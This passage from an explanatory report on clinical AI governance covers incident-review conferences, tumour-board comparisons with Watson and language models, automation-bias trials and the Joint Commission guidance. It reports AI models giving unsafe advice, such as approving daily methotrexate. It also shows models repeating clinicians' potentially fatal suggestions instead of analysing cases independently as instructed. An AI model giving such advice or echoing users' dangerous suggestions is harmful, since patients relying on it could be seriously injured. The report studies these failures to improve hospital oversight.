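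There is better evidence that conferences can lead to corrective action. Samost-Williams and colleagues found seven studies of conferences that brought together several professions or specialties involved in operations. Over 21 months, one hospital discussed 11 cases and started 23 improvement projects, 15 of which it completed. None of the seven studies had a control group, so some of those projects might have happened anyway. Many other conferences don't lead to such projects. De Vos and colleagues describe a familiar pattern, "rinse and repeat", in which the group discusses a case, notes the lessons and moves on to the next presentation. They suggest attaching a committee to the conference to carry out its plans. *Defining a high-quality and effective morbidity and mortality conference* (Beaulieu-Jones, Wilson and Howard, 2023) likewise includes formal channels for quality improvement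 among the features of a good conference.

Few studies measured what happened to patients. Slater and colleagues describe a department that made its conference part of a repeated cycle of planning, testing and correcting changes. Afterwards, fewer patients had leaks where surgeons had rejoined the bowel. In another study, age-adjusted mortality fell after three hospitals and an outpatient centre introduced structured error analysis and report cards for surgeons. But these institutions also restricted or removed the privileges of 3% of their surgeons, which may explain some of the improvement. *Characteristics of morbidity and mortality conferences* mentions individual hospitals that had fewer cardiac arrests or cases of pneumonia in ventilated patients, and others that had no improvement.

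Conferences plausibly make patients safer, particularly where someone follows up the decisions, but nobody has shown this convincingly. Many other things affect complication rates, so the effect of a meeting is hard to isolate.

Morbidity and mortality conferences miss most of what goes wrong. Slater and colleagues cite a comparison at Massachusetts General Hospital between the surgical conference and a national registry that collects data for 30 days after each operation. The conference recorded a death rate of 0.9% and a complication rate of 6.4%, while the registry recorded 1.9% and 28.9%. If surgeons report fewer than a quarter of their complications, clinicians will probably report an even smaller share of AI failures to a conference, because the influence of software, unlike a wound infection, is often invisible.

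### From detection to corrective action

The AI version comes from Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*. It covers errors and near misses involving AI tools that clinicians use, including events in which the AI's contribution is uncertain but plausible. A doctor's use of an unapproved chatbot counts, but a patient's own use of one doesn't. Disputes in which nobody made an error still belong with ethics consultation. The review has five steps:

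1. Someone detects a possible failure through a staff report, a chart review, an audit or monitoring of the tool's overall performance.
2. A clinician fills in a standard intake form.
3. Staff preserve the evidence, including the input, the output, the tool's version and any logs.
4. A group from several professions reconstructs the event and classifies it.
5. The group assigns a corrective action to a named owner with a deadline, and follows it up.

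The clinician reports only what a clinician can be expected to know. An investigator adds the technical details if possible, and the review goes ahead either way.

Reviewers then classify the event in four parts: the condition that exposed the weakness (trigger), how the tool or its use produced the risk (mechanism), the effect on care (clinical pathway), and the remedy (corrective action). For example, a bystander might say that a sick person seems fine, the model might give that remark too much weight, and the patient might get less urgent care than he needs. The hospital could respond by testing the model on cases with falsely reassuring remarks and adding a rule that escalates dangerous symptoms whatever bystanders say.

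Separating the trigger from the mechanism helps reviewers choose the right remedy. In this example, telling bystanders to say less would be useless, because the fault lies in how the model handles what they say.

Mui and colleagues trace the event from the patient's record through the input, the output, the screen and the clinician's interpretation to the action taken, and ask where the risk entered and why nothing stopped it. They also want reviewers to avoid choosing between blaming the clinician and blaming the software.

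### The methotrexate case

Methotrexate treats rheumatoid arthritis at a low dose that patients take once a week. Taking the same dose every day can kill them. Mui and colleagues use this well-known hazard in one of their illustrative cases and complete the intake form roughly as follows.

| Intake field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case title | Methotrexate, daily instead of weekly |
| Report source | Clinician report |
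| Setting | Primary care, new patient |
| AI tool | Claude Opus 4.7, a language model |
| User's role | Primary care physician |
| Clinical context | Medication refill |
| Input | A 54-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis wants a refill of methotrexate 10 mg daily, as printed on her pill bottle. Outside records give the dose but no schedule. Her blood counts and liver tests are normal. |
| Output | Refill 10 mg daily with folic acid, continue routine monitoring, and repeat the blood tests in six weeks |
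| Expected safe output | Identify daily dosing as a high-risk error, verify the schedule before refilling, and warn of toxicity |
| Observed failure | The model accepted the daily schedule |
| Potential harm | Damage to the mouth and gut lining, low blood counts, liver injury, infection, hospital admission or death |
| Supporting literature | Two journal articles and a list of drugs that are risky for older adults |

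If the intended dose was 10 mg a week, the woman would have taken 42 doses instead of six by her next blood test.

The model's general instructions were to name any missing information and explain how that would change its recommendation. The model didn't mention the missing schedule, which was the most important fact in the case. A hospital therefore can't treat a well-written instruction as a safety check.

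Mui and colleagues classify the case like this:

- Trigger: an incomplete medication history, together with a bottle that said "daily"
- Mechanism: the model deferred to a wrong outside source and failed to recognise a high-risk dosing error
- Clinical pathway: an inappropriate medication recommendation that could cause severe harm if the physician accepted it
- Corrective action: an automatic check of methotrexate frequency, a step to verify the medication history, a warning when outside records for a high-risk drug are incomplete, pharmacist review of high-risk refills, and monitoring of similar AI-assisted refills

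The automatic check is probably the best of these remedies. A fixed rule that stops a daily methotrexate order for arthritis works the same way every time, and it would also catch the mistake if a doctor made it without AI. Warnings and pharmacist review depend on people who may be busy. Monitoring won't protect the next patient, but it can show whether the other measures work. The worked example gives no owner or deadline for any of the five, although the framework requires both.

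All five remedies also concern future refills, but this patient may already be in danger. Her bottle says "daily", so she may have been taking seven times the right dose, and whoever produced the label may have made the same mistake for other people. Someone should ask her that day how she takes the tablets, arrange any urgent treatment, and call the pharmacy and her former clinic. A review that focuses on the AI can easily overlook the human error that misled it.

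Mui and colleagues don't complete the investigator's form for this case. Its ten fields would lead to questions like these:

| Investigator's field | Question about the methotrexate refill |
|---|---|
| Tool owner | Which department or vendor is responsible for the tool? |
| Approved use | Did the hospital approve it for medication refills? |
| Actual use | Did the physician ask for advice, or for an order ready to sign? |
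| Deployment status | Was the tool approved, on trial, or the physician's own account? |
| Version and configuration | Which model, instructions and settings were active that day? |
| Source data | Why did the outside records lack a schedule? |
| Auditability | Do logs show the input, the output and what the physician did next? |
| Monitoring and detection | Should an existing check on high-risk drugs have caught the error? |
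| Corrective-action pathway | Can the hospital add the frequency check, or must the vendor do it? |
| Governance vulnerability | Does a missing record or failed control point to a wider weakness? |

Mui and colleagues say that clinicians should report the action taken, but none of the form's twelve intake fields records it, and it isn't clear from the methotrexate example whether the physician signed the refill. A group that doesn't know whether the clinician followed or overrode the output can't learn anything about automation bias, so a hospital that adopts the form should add a field for the action taken.

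### A small test of the classification

Two clinicians tried out the framework by independently classifying five cases. Besides the methotrexate refill, these involved an antibiotic that interacts with the blood thinner warfarin, a missing dose calculation for a child with an ear infection, a contraceptive that was unsafe after a blood clot, and steroid treatment around the time of an operation. Each clinician made four classifications per case, and they agreed on all 20.

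Both reviewers, Basu and Mui, helped write the framework, so they already shared an understanding of its terms. The classifications are also long free-text descriptions, and Mui and colleagues don't explain how similar two descriptions had to be to count as agreement. Five cases are also very few. Two reviewers who would fully agree on only 55% of cases in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of agreeing on five in a row (0.55^5).

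The cases were illustrative vignettes rather than incidents from patients' care. Mui and colleagues produced them with two language models under a single set of instructions, and they don't report how often either model gave the unsafe answer when asked the same question again. Each vignette has one clear medication error with a known correct answer. Real reviews would include harder events, such as a delayed diagnosis that may or may not be related to an alert that didn't fire.

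The test therefore shows that two people who designed the framework could apply it consistently to simple cases. It didn't measure whether hospitals that use the framework correct faults sooner or harm fewer patients. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the framework prospectively, on new events as they occur. They suggest that future studies measure how well hospitals detect events, how quickly they respond and how often preventable failures recur. Recurrence would be the most informative of these measures for patients, if the hospital looks for repeat failures instead of waiting for reports.

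### Records that disappear

An AI failure may leave a conference with much less evidence than a surgical case, where it can usually rely on the operation note, the scans and the memories of the people in the room. The vendor may have replaced the model since the event, or may refuse to reveal the instructions it adds to each request. If the doctor used a private chatbot account, the hospital has no log.

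Asking the model the same question again is a poor substitute for the original record. Suppose a model gives the dangerous methotrexate advice one time in ten. Even if the vendor hasn't changed anything, ten repetitions have a 35% chance of all producing safe answers (0.9^10). Failing to reproduce an error is therefore weak evidence that the clinician misremembered it.

Mui and colleagues recommend that staff record missing logs, unknown versions and outputs they can't reproduce as limitations of the review. Where relevant, the review group should also treat the gap as a fault in the hospital's governance and assign someone to correct it. This is sensible because otherwise the least transparent tools would have the fewest completed reviews and might appear safest.

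The clinician who notices the problem is often the only person who can still save the evidence. She should copy the input and output, photograph the screen if necessary, and note the time and what she did next, all within the hospital's approved systems because the material identifies a patient. The hospital can also use its contracts to require vendors to keep logs for a fixed period, announce version changes and supply records for a safety review.

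Mui and colleagues acknowledge that a conference, like ethics consultation on request, will mostly miss failures in which clinicians don't recognise the AI's involvement. Timothé Ménard and Katrina Bramstedt, writing in the Journal of Hospital Ethics, cite a study of 148 final-year medical students in the UK, in which a median of only 61% spotted the errors a language model had made in written cases. A conference should therefore also take cases from samples like those the French boards review, and from searches for known hazards, such as a search for every AI-assisted methotrexate refill in the past year.

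### Independence and confidentiality

For Mui and colleagues, a hospital needs at least four things in place before it can run these reviews properly:

- a review group that is accountable for its work and independent of the people who develop the AI or manage relations with vendors
- a duty to report to the hospital's patient safety or quality committee
- explicit authority to assign corrective actions to clinical staff, informatics staff and vendors, and to track them
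- a defined threshold for taking a problem to the hospital's leaders, the vendor, regulators or other outside authorities

The independence requirement is a reason not to have the AI governance committee oversee the conference, since its members may have built, bought or approved the tool. It would be better for the patient safety committee to oversee it, and for the governance committee to receive the findings and have to answer them. Mui and colleagues don't specify a threshold for escalation. A hospital could escalate any severe harm, any repeat of a failure it thought it had corrected, and any refusal by a vendor to supply records.

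Staff speak more freely in a review if their words can't later be used in a lawsuit. In the United States, review materials may qualify as "patient safety work product" if the hospital conducts the review within a qualifying patient safety evaluation system, its formal process for collecting and analysing safety information. Federal law generally keeps such material confidential and out of lawsuits. Mui and colleagues say only that AI reviews may receive this protection, so a hospital should get legal advice before promising staff confidentiality.

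The protection doesn't extend to the patient's original medical record. Staff should therefore record the facts of her care there, including the AI's output if it influenced treatment, and keep the group's deliberations only in the protected file. Lawyers will need to determine whether the protection covers a vendor's routine logs. Keeping the discussion confidential is reasonable because it makes people more willing to admit mistakes, but hospitals must not use confidentiality to withhold the facts from the person who was harmed.

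### What an ethicist adds

Mui and colleagues propose a standing group that includes clinical, informatics, patient safety and operational staff, with pharmacists or other specialists as needed. They don't mention an ethicist or a patient. Neither form has a question about whether the patient knew about the AI, whether anyone told her about the error, or whether some patients face a higher risk than others. An ethicist could raise these questions, though no study appears to have tested whether including an ethicist changes a conference's decisions.

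The most urgent question is what to tell the patient. In another article in the Journal of Hospital Ethics, the paediatric surgeon Niall Jones and Bramstedt, a bioethicist, describe a fictional case in which a surgeon uses an AI-assisted robot to repair a baby's hernia. A stitch catches part of the bowel. When the baby becomes ill, the surgeon operates again and sees bruised bowel, but doesn't look for the cause. Three weeks after the repair, a colleague performs emergency surgery, finds 35 centimetres of dead bowel and tells the mother what caused it. The original surgeon denies responsibility, the hospital disciplines the colleague for speaking out, and nobody examines the robot.

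Jones and Bramstedt think the colleague was obliged to tell the mother, and that the hospital should have investigated the robot as well as the surgeon. They add that software can produce the words of an apology but can't take responsibility, so the surgeon has to disclose the error and apologise. An ethicist can help staff who hesitate to report a colleague, and can refocus a hostile discussion on the patient.

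Disclosure shouldn't wait for the conference, even though the hospital often won't yet know whether the AI contributed. The surgeon can tell the family what happened, say that the hospital is checking the robot's part in it, and agree on a date to report back. After a near miss, whether to tell the patient depends on what the patient can do with the information. The woman with the methotrexate needs to know at once that her bottle is wrong. If her physician rejected the AI's advice, knowing about it would help her little. But if the physician followed it and she was harmed, an explanation that omitted the AI would be misleading.

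Jones and Bramstedt give the surgeon the main responsibility for safe use, but they also give developers a weighty one. This need not conflict with searching for causes across the whole system, because the person who owes the patient an explanation may not be the person best placed to prevent a repeat. The physician should talk to the woman about her methotrexate, and the informatics team should install the frequency check. The danger in stressing the clinician's responsibility is that a hospital may stop there and leave the tool unchanged. Bramstedt works for Roche, which develops medical technology, and owns its stock. Jones is a paid member of the company's ethics advisory committee. They do, however, call for investigations by manufacturers.

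An ethicist can raise the question of fairness by asking which other patients are exposed to the same failure. In the methotrexate case, an incomplete record from another clinic triggered the failure, so people who often change doctors would be at higher risk, as would those who can't easily explain their treatment in the clinic's language. One case can't establish a pattern, but the hospital can use it to decide which records to search.

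Consent is harder when the tool affects treatment directly. In Jones and Bramstedt's other fictional case, a surgeon refuses to stop performing AI-assisted operations on babies with a blocked bowel, despite a 90% failure rate. Jones and Bramstedt say hospitals need to re-evaluate their consent forms so that families know about such devices, and they ask whether parents should hear about the failure rate beforehand. Parents clearly should, but their consent doesn't make an operation that usually fails acceptable when safer treatment is available.

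That raises the question of whether to use the tool at all. A conference tends to look for repairs, and each repair makes it easier to keep the tool. An ethicist can ask what the language model adds to a routine refill that a fixed rule and a pharmacist couldn't provide more safely. For the surgical robot, Jones and Bramstedt suggest quarantining the device, asking the manufacturer to investigate and halting the procedure until someone has corrected every contributing fault. The hospital should save its own copy of the logs before the robot leaves the building.

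## Tumour boards compared with an AI system

A tumour board is a regular meeting of cancer specialists who agree on treatment for individual patients. It can reject bad advice before it reaches the patient, whereas a morbidity and mortality conference usually meets after something has gone wrong. The board at Manipal Hospital in Bengaluru, India, had 12 to 15 oncologists who met weekly, according to The ASCO Post. Tumour boards are a useful model for an ethics committee because they decide one case at a time on a fixed schedule, and researchers have compared their decisions directly with an AI system's.

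### Watson for Oncology

The best-known comparison involved Watson for Oncology, a program that IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. It sorted a patient's possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". In *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018) tested the program on 638 breast cancers that the Manipal board had considered between 2014 and 2016.

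Healio (2016) reported that oncologists who hadn't heard the board's deliberations entered the data into Watson. The researchers counted an agreement if the board's choice was among the treatments Watson recommended or listed for consideration. Watson produced its recommendations in 2016, when some of the board's decisions were already two years old, so the board did a second, blinded review of every case of disagreement. After that review, there was agreement in 93% of cases.

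The health informatics researcher Enrico Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, pointed out that agreement in the first comparison was only 73%. In 46% of cases, the board chose a treatment that Watson recommended, not just listed for consideration. He also noted that the second review could only raise the agreement rate, because the board never reconsidered the cases in which it had agreed with Watson. Based on the rounded percentages, the board switched to a treatment on Watson's list in about 127 of the 172 disagreements. If it had also switched away from Watson's list in 10% of the 466 original agreements, the final rate would have been about 86%.

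Agreement was lower for cancers at stage I or IV than at stage II or III, and lower in most older age groups than in patients under 45. Coiera suggests that doctors may have considered other illnesses and whether an older patient would want aggressive treatment. Somashekhar and colleagues found no effect of a tumour's receptor status, which determines what drugs may work. But *Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, current applications and future role* summarises an earlier conference report that gave 68% agreement for triple-negative cancers and 35% for HER2-negative ones. The report put overall agreement at 90%, but gave nearly 80% for cancers that hadn't spread and 45% for those that had. An overall rate can't be higher than the rates in both its groups, so these figures must use different definitions of agreement.

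Several of the study's authors worked for IBM, and Manipal had recently adopted the product. Later results varied widely. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review, found 26 studies of Watson for Oncology in five countries, with agreement ranging from 23.2% to 95.83%. Agreement tended to be lower where patients had limited access to the treatments Watson recommended. IBM sold much of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners in 2022.

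### Language models at a live board

Most newer studies give a language model the records of past patients and compare its answers with a board's decisions. Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, instead tested two models at a working board in Mainz, Germany, on 17 patients with head and neck cancer who were awaiting a decision.

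Before each meeting, the researchers gave both models the information from each patient's registration form. The board, which had 8 to 12 members, didn't know which patients were in the study. It discussed each case as usual and saw the models' recommendations only after reaching a decision. The research ethics committee that approved the study had insisted on this order, and allowed the board to change its decision only if a recommendation showed that it had overlooked or misjudged something.

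The board made a change in one of 17 cases, adding a follow-up examination after one model flagged an incidental finding on a CT scan that nobody had followed up. This result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from close to zero to 29%.

| | Gemma 3 (12b) | gpt-oss (20b) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the board on whether to aim for a cure | 16 of 17 cases | 10 of 17 cases |
| Gave the same first-line treatment as the board | 6 of 17 cases | 7 of 17 cases |
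| Gave no clear treatment recommendation | 0 of 17 cases | 7 of 17 cases |
| Members thought the answer could improve the decision | 28 of 93 ratings | 19 of 83 ratings |
| Members thought the answer could endanger the patient | 25 of 93 ratings | 14 of 83 ratings |

The model that agreed more often on whether to aim for a cure also received more warnings of danger, in 27% of ratings against 17%. In all seven of its disagreements on that question, gpt-oss recommended more tests instead of a treatment. Needless tests can delay treatment, but they are usually less dangerous than a confident wrong answer. The models' mistakes included mistaking a diagnostic tonsil removal for an operation to cure the cancer, and overlooking earlier radiotherapy recorded in the documents.

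Both models were small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, so these results are weak evidence of how the strongest models would perform. The sample was also very small. Buhr and colleagues calculated that a study would need about 240 patients to detect a difference in how often the two models could improve a decision.

Retrospective studies have more cases but less realistic conditions. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* compared several models' answers with a board's decisions on 107 patients with cancers of the liver, pancreas or bile ducts, and found agreement of roughly 60% to 70%. The board had chosen chemotherapy for 77 of the 107, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have matched the board's choice of treatment type for 72% of patients.

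Agreement with the board also depends on the model and the information it receives. In *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, one widely used model agreed substantially with the board, while a more cautious one agreed less. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* found that Gemini 2.5, a general model with access to guidelines, agreed with the board more often than MedGemma, a medical model without that access. A hospital therefore can't assume that a published agreement rate applies to its own model and settings.

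### Why agreement isn't safety

An agreement rate is an imperfect measure of a program's accuracy because boards can be wrong and their decisions change. The Manipal board changed its mind in most of the cases it reconsidered, probably in part because new treatments had become available. A program's recommendation that differed from the board's 2014 decision may have been more up to date.

The board and the program can also both be wrong. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* compared both sets of recommendations with German guidelines in 30 cases. Both fully followed the guidelines in 17. When the board departed from the guidelines, ChatGPT was more likely to do so too. Some of these shared departures may have been sensible responses to difficult cases and others shared mistakes, but an agreement rate counts both as successes.

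Doctors may sometimes agree with an AI system only because they share its training. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, three breast cancer experts reviewed 88 cases that Watson for Oncology had also assessed. One expert had practised at Memorial Sloan Kettering, where doctors had helped train Watson. She chose Watson's recommended treatment in 84% of her cases, compared with 75% for the other two experts. The difference could be due to chance, but a hospital that uses a program trained by another centre's doctors should expect more agreement from staff who have worked at that centre.

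In the same study, the experts chose a treatment that Watson advised against in only 12% of their reviews, but seven of the 88 cases accounted for 59% of those disagreements. An ethics committee would learn more from reading those seven cases than from the 12% average.

Rare dangerous advice is even easier to miss. Suppose two programs each agree with a board in 93 of 100 cases. One program suggests a different but equally effective drug in all seven disagreements. The other does the same in six, but in the seventh it recommends a drug that would be fatal for a patient with a weak heart. Their agreement rates would not show this difference, and a study as small as the one in Mainz would probably include no such case.

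A tumour board and an AI system may also agree on a treatment that the patient doesn't want. As with the mortality score for the woman on a home ventilator, statistics won't show this problem, so an ethics committee can help most in such cases.

Coiera's broader objection is that agreement measures a step in care rather than patient outcomes. Better decisions may not measurably improve health. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a large randomised trial in which a generative AI tool improved the quality of clinicians' decisions but didn't significantly change patients' short-term outcomes.

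### Whether doctors catch wrong advice

An AI system's mistakes are harmful mainly when doctors don't notice them. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised experiment in *JAMA* in which clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI recommendations made the clinicians less accurate, and showing them a visual explanation of the AI's output didn't eliminate the effect. This was early evidence that doctors can't always spot a bad recommendation by looking at the reasons for it.

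Training doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the original recommendations, while the others received versions with deliberate errors in three cases.

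The physicians who received the errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the whole loss occurred in the three altered cases, their scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. A hospital would tolerate far fewer errors than one in every two cases, so the trial measures how vulnerable doctors are to bad advice but doesn't show how often that advice would harm patients.

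Warnings may help reduce automation bias. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training faced a similar test with ChatGPT-5.1. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But if the models all miss the same error, the light could be green for a dangerous answer.

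The apparent seriousness of automation bias also depends on which cases are counted. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial of a program for reading lung tissue samples, run by the program's developers. Pathologists made a worse diagnosis by adopting a wrong prediction in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the program was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264, so its errors misled pathologists about one time in ten. A committee needs both figures because the first reflects the total harm with a very accurate program, while the second shows how well pathologists protect patients when it fails.

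### Experiments in which doctors answered first

Two experiments suggest that making doctors commit to an answer before they see AI advice gives them only limited protection against giving in to it.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. For each question, the physicians recorded an answer, then saw a language model's answer with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each citation supported the model's answer and could then revise their own.

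With the AI's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 decisions where a citation seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 2 of 25 where none did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the misleading citations at random, but the results suggest that writing down an answer first offers little protection against a persuasive citation.

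In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images before and after seeing an AI estimate. The question was whether the percentage was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments, the experts changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

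Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's advice gained a lot from it in one experiment, but lost more correct judgements than they gained in the other. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so neither can show whether the order mattered.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomised 70 American physicians to see the answer of a customised GPT-4 system either before or after they made their own diagnosis. Those who saw it first scored 85%, those who saw it second scored 82%, and physicians without AI scored 75%. The 3-point difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts most likely to affect a patient's care, those who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second.

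This is evidence against the idea that judging first always leads to better decisions. The likely explanation is that the AI system was better at these cases than most of the physicians. It scored 87% on its own, so physicians who leaned towards its answers usually did better. The trial wasn't designed to compare the two orders when the AI is wrong, which is when judging first should matter most.

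### Doctors can also mislead the AI

In the same trial, the physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system had instructions to analyse the case independently before it considered their views, but it often didn't. In a sample of cases, it listed all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it hadn't. A physician might have mistaken this overlap for independent confirmation.

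Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a clinician's opinion affects AI diagnoses, using simulations with 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight language models. When the models were given an expert's opinion, they included the correct diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. The models probably achieved some of that gain by copying, because the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis. When they were given the opinion of a simulated clinician who had missed the diagnosis, they included the correct diagnosis less often, by 5.4 points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o.

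The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Doctors had rated each of the simulated clinician's bad suggestions by the harm it could cause. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal ones, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting 11.1%. Running each model 20 times and keeping only the suggestions that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average repetition rate for potentially fatal suggestions from 32.1% to 5.3%. Telling a model that the clinician was uncertain also helped. The clinicians' opinions were scripted, so the size of the effect in hospitals is unknown.

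A tumour board needs its doctors to form their opinions independently of the AI, and it also needs the AI's answer to be independent of the doctors' opinions. If a member types "probably lymphoma, do you agree?" and brings the answer to the board, the AI may only be repeating the member's opinion, and the board may mistake it for a second one.

### A rule for meetings

These findings support a procedure in which the members and the AI system each reach an answer before either influences the other:

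1. Before the meeting, someone gives the AI system the patient's record without any member's opinion and saves the output where the members can't see it.
2. Each member reads the record and writes down a recommendation and the main reason for it.
3. The chair shows the members the AI output, and they discuss the differences.
4. Any member who changes an answer writes down why. If the reason is a source that the AI cited, someone opens the source and checks that it applies to this patient.
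5. The secretary keeps the original answers, the AI output and the final decision.

The Mainz board followed part of this procedure. The models produced their answers before the meeting, and the board decided before seeing them. However, the members reached a joint decision without recording individual ones, so a senior surgeon could have swayed the others. The registration form also included comments and the question for the board, and either could have indicated what the referring doctor thought.

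The best argument for the rule is that it leaves a record of members' original answers. Without that record, nobody can tell whether members agreed with the AI or gave in to it. Once the right answer is known, a committee can also count how often the AI led members to correct a wrong answer and how often it led them to abandon a correct one. In the Vanderbilt dispute between two diagnosticians, such a record would have shown whether the physician who sided with the AI had reached the diagnosis independently. The evidence that the rule prevents errors is much weaker, since doctors still abandoned correct answers after committing to them.

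Ethics committee members should write down their choice of treatment, what the patient is known to want, and which harms matter most to the patient. Otherwise, a detailed AI recommendation about survival could dominate the discussion, and the committee might never consider whether the patient wants the treatment.

The rule takes time. In Mainz, preparing a case took about 15 minutes, only a few minutes more than usual, and discussing the AI output took a few minutes. Individual written answers would add to this. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first spent an average of 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds excluding those who hadn't followed the instructions. For a board of 11, a similar difference would add 10 to 17 minutes of staff time per case, or roughly three and a half to five and a half hours a week if the board discussed 20 cases a week. An ethics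 committee that reviewed three recommendations a month would need less than an hour of extra staff time a month.

The rule may also reduce accuracy when the AI system is better than the members at a particular task, because it could make them slower to accept good advice. The rule doesn't suit urgent recommendations such as deterioration alerts. A hospital should therefore reserve it for decisions that allow time for thought and where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

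No clinical ethics committee appears to have tested the rule, and the Mainz study had no comparison group. A hospital could test it safely on closed cases by planting errors in some of the AI recommendations and randomly deciding whether members see the output before or after they write their own answers. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 decisions in which the AI was wrong (35%). A test would need about 280 individual judgements of wrong advice to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 35% and 20%. A committee of 11 could produce that many from 26 cases with planted errors, but it would need more cases in practice because members' answers to the same case aren't fully independent. Several hospitals could share the work.

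## The Joint Commission guidance of 2025

The Joint Commission accredits most American hospitals, so hospitals have reason to take even its voluntary guidance on AI seriously. In September 2025 it published such guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an alliance of health systems, technology companies and patient groups. The two organisations ask hospitals to test AI tools, monitor them and report failures, but they don't mention ethics committees.

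### What the guidance asks

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, by the Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI, has seven elements:

1. AI policies and governance structures
2. patient privacy and transparency
3. data security and limits on how others may use the data
4. ongoing quality monitoring
5. voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events
6. assessment of risks and biases
7. education and training

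The guidance recommends that a hospital have a formal governance structure, led by someone with technical expertise, to oversee its AI tools from selection onwards. This structure should keep the governing board informed about how staff use AI and what goes wrong. It doesn't have to be a new committee. Its members could include executives, clinicians, security specialists, safety staff, and patients or caregivers. The committees at UW Health and Michigan appear to have neither patients nor caregivers.

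The guidance asks for local validation but lets a hospital leave part of this work to the vendor. Before buying a tool, a hospital should ask the vendor how it tested the tool and whether it will validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. The hospital should also make sure that someone has tuned or tested the tool on local data. A vendor has an interest in a good result, and its choice of definitions can make the tool look better than it is, as Epic's did with its sepsis model. A hospital that relies on a vendor's test should therefore at least choose the patients and define the outcome itself.

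Under the guidance, a hospital using a tool should name the people who monitor it, check its outputs and relevant outcomes, and report errors to the hospital's leaders and the vendor. How often it does this should depend on how directly the tool informs decisions about patients and what could happen if it performs badly. The hospital may also need to check the tool after the vendor updates it. The guidance combines scheduled and triggered review, but it focuses on the tool's performance rather than on whether a recommendation suited the patient.

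Hospitals should treat unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and sharp drops in performance after an update like other patient safety events. Staff would record them in the usual incident system. The hospital could then send the details, without names, to an independent body such as a Patient Safety Organization, a federally listed group that collects confidential reports. This could reveal patterns that no single hospital would notice. A clinic that sees a language model approve daily methotrexate may think the error is a freak event, but a body that receives the same report from ten clinics would see that it recurs. Reporting would still miss errors that staff don't recognise.

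### Where an ethicist could fit in

The guidance lists "regulatory/ethical compliance" among the kinds of expertise that the governance team could include, but it does not name an ethicist. Compliance staff usually check whether a hospital follows its rules, but the woman on a home ventilator needed somebody to question the rule that linked a high mortality score to comfort care. The guidance also advises hospitals to use existing structures for monitoring, and gives quality, patient safety and compliance as examples, but not ethics.

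An ethics committee could still help a hospital decide when to tell patients about AI. Under the guidance, hospitals should notify patients "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care, and obtain consent "where and when relevant". *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) observes that these words leave the hard questions open, such as whether every radiology report needs a disclaimer. A committee could answer them tool by tool. It might decide that a general notice is enough for a program that sorts X-rays, but that a patient should hear about a suicide-risk score before anyone uses it to justify a psychiatric hold.

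### How often to review

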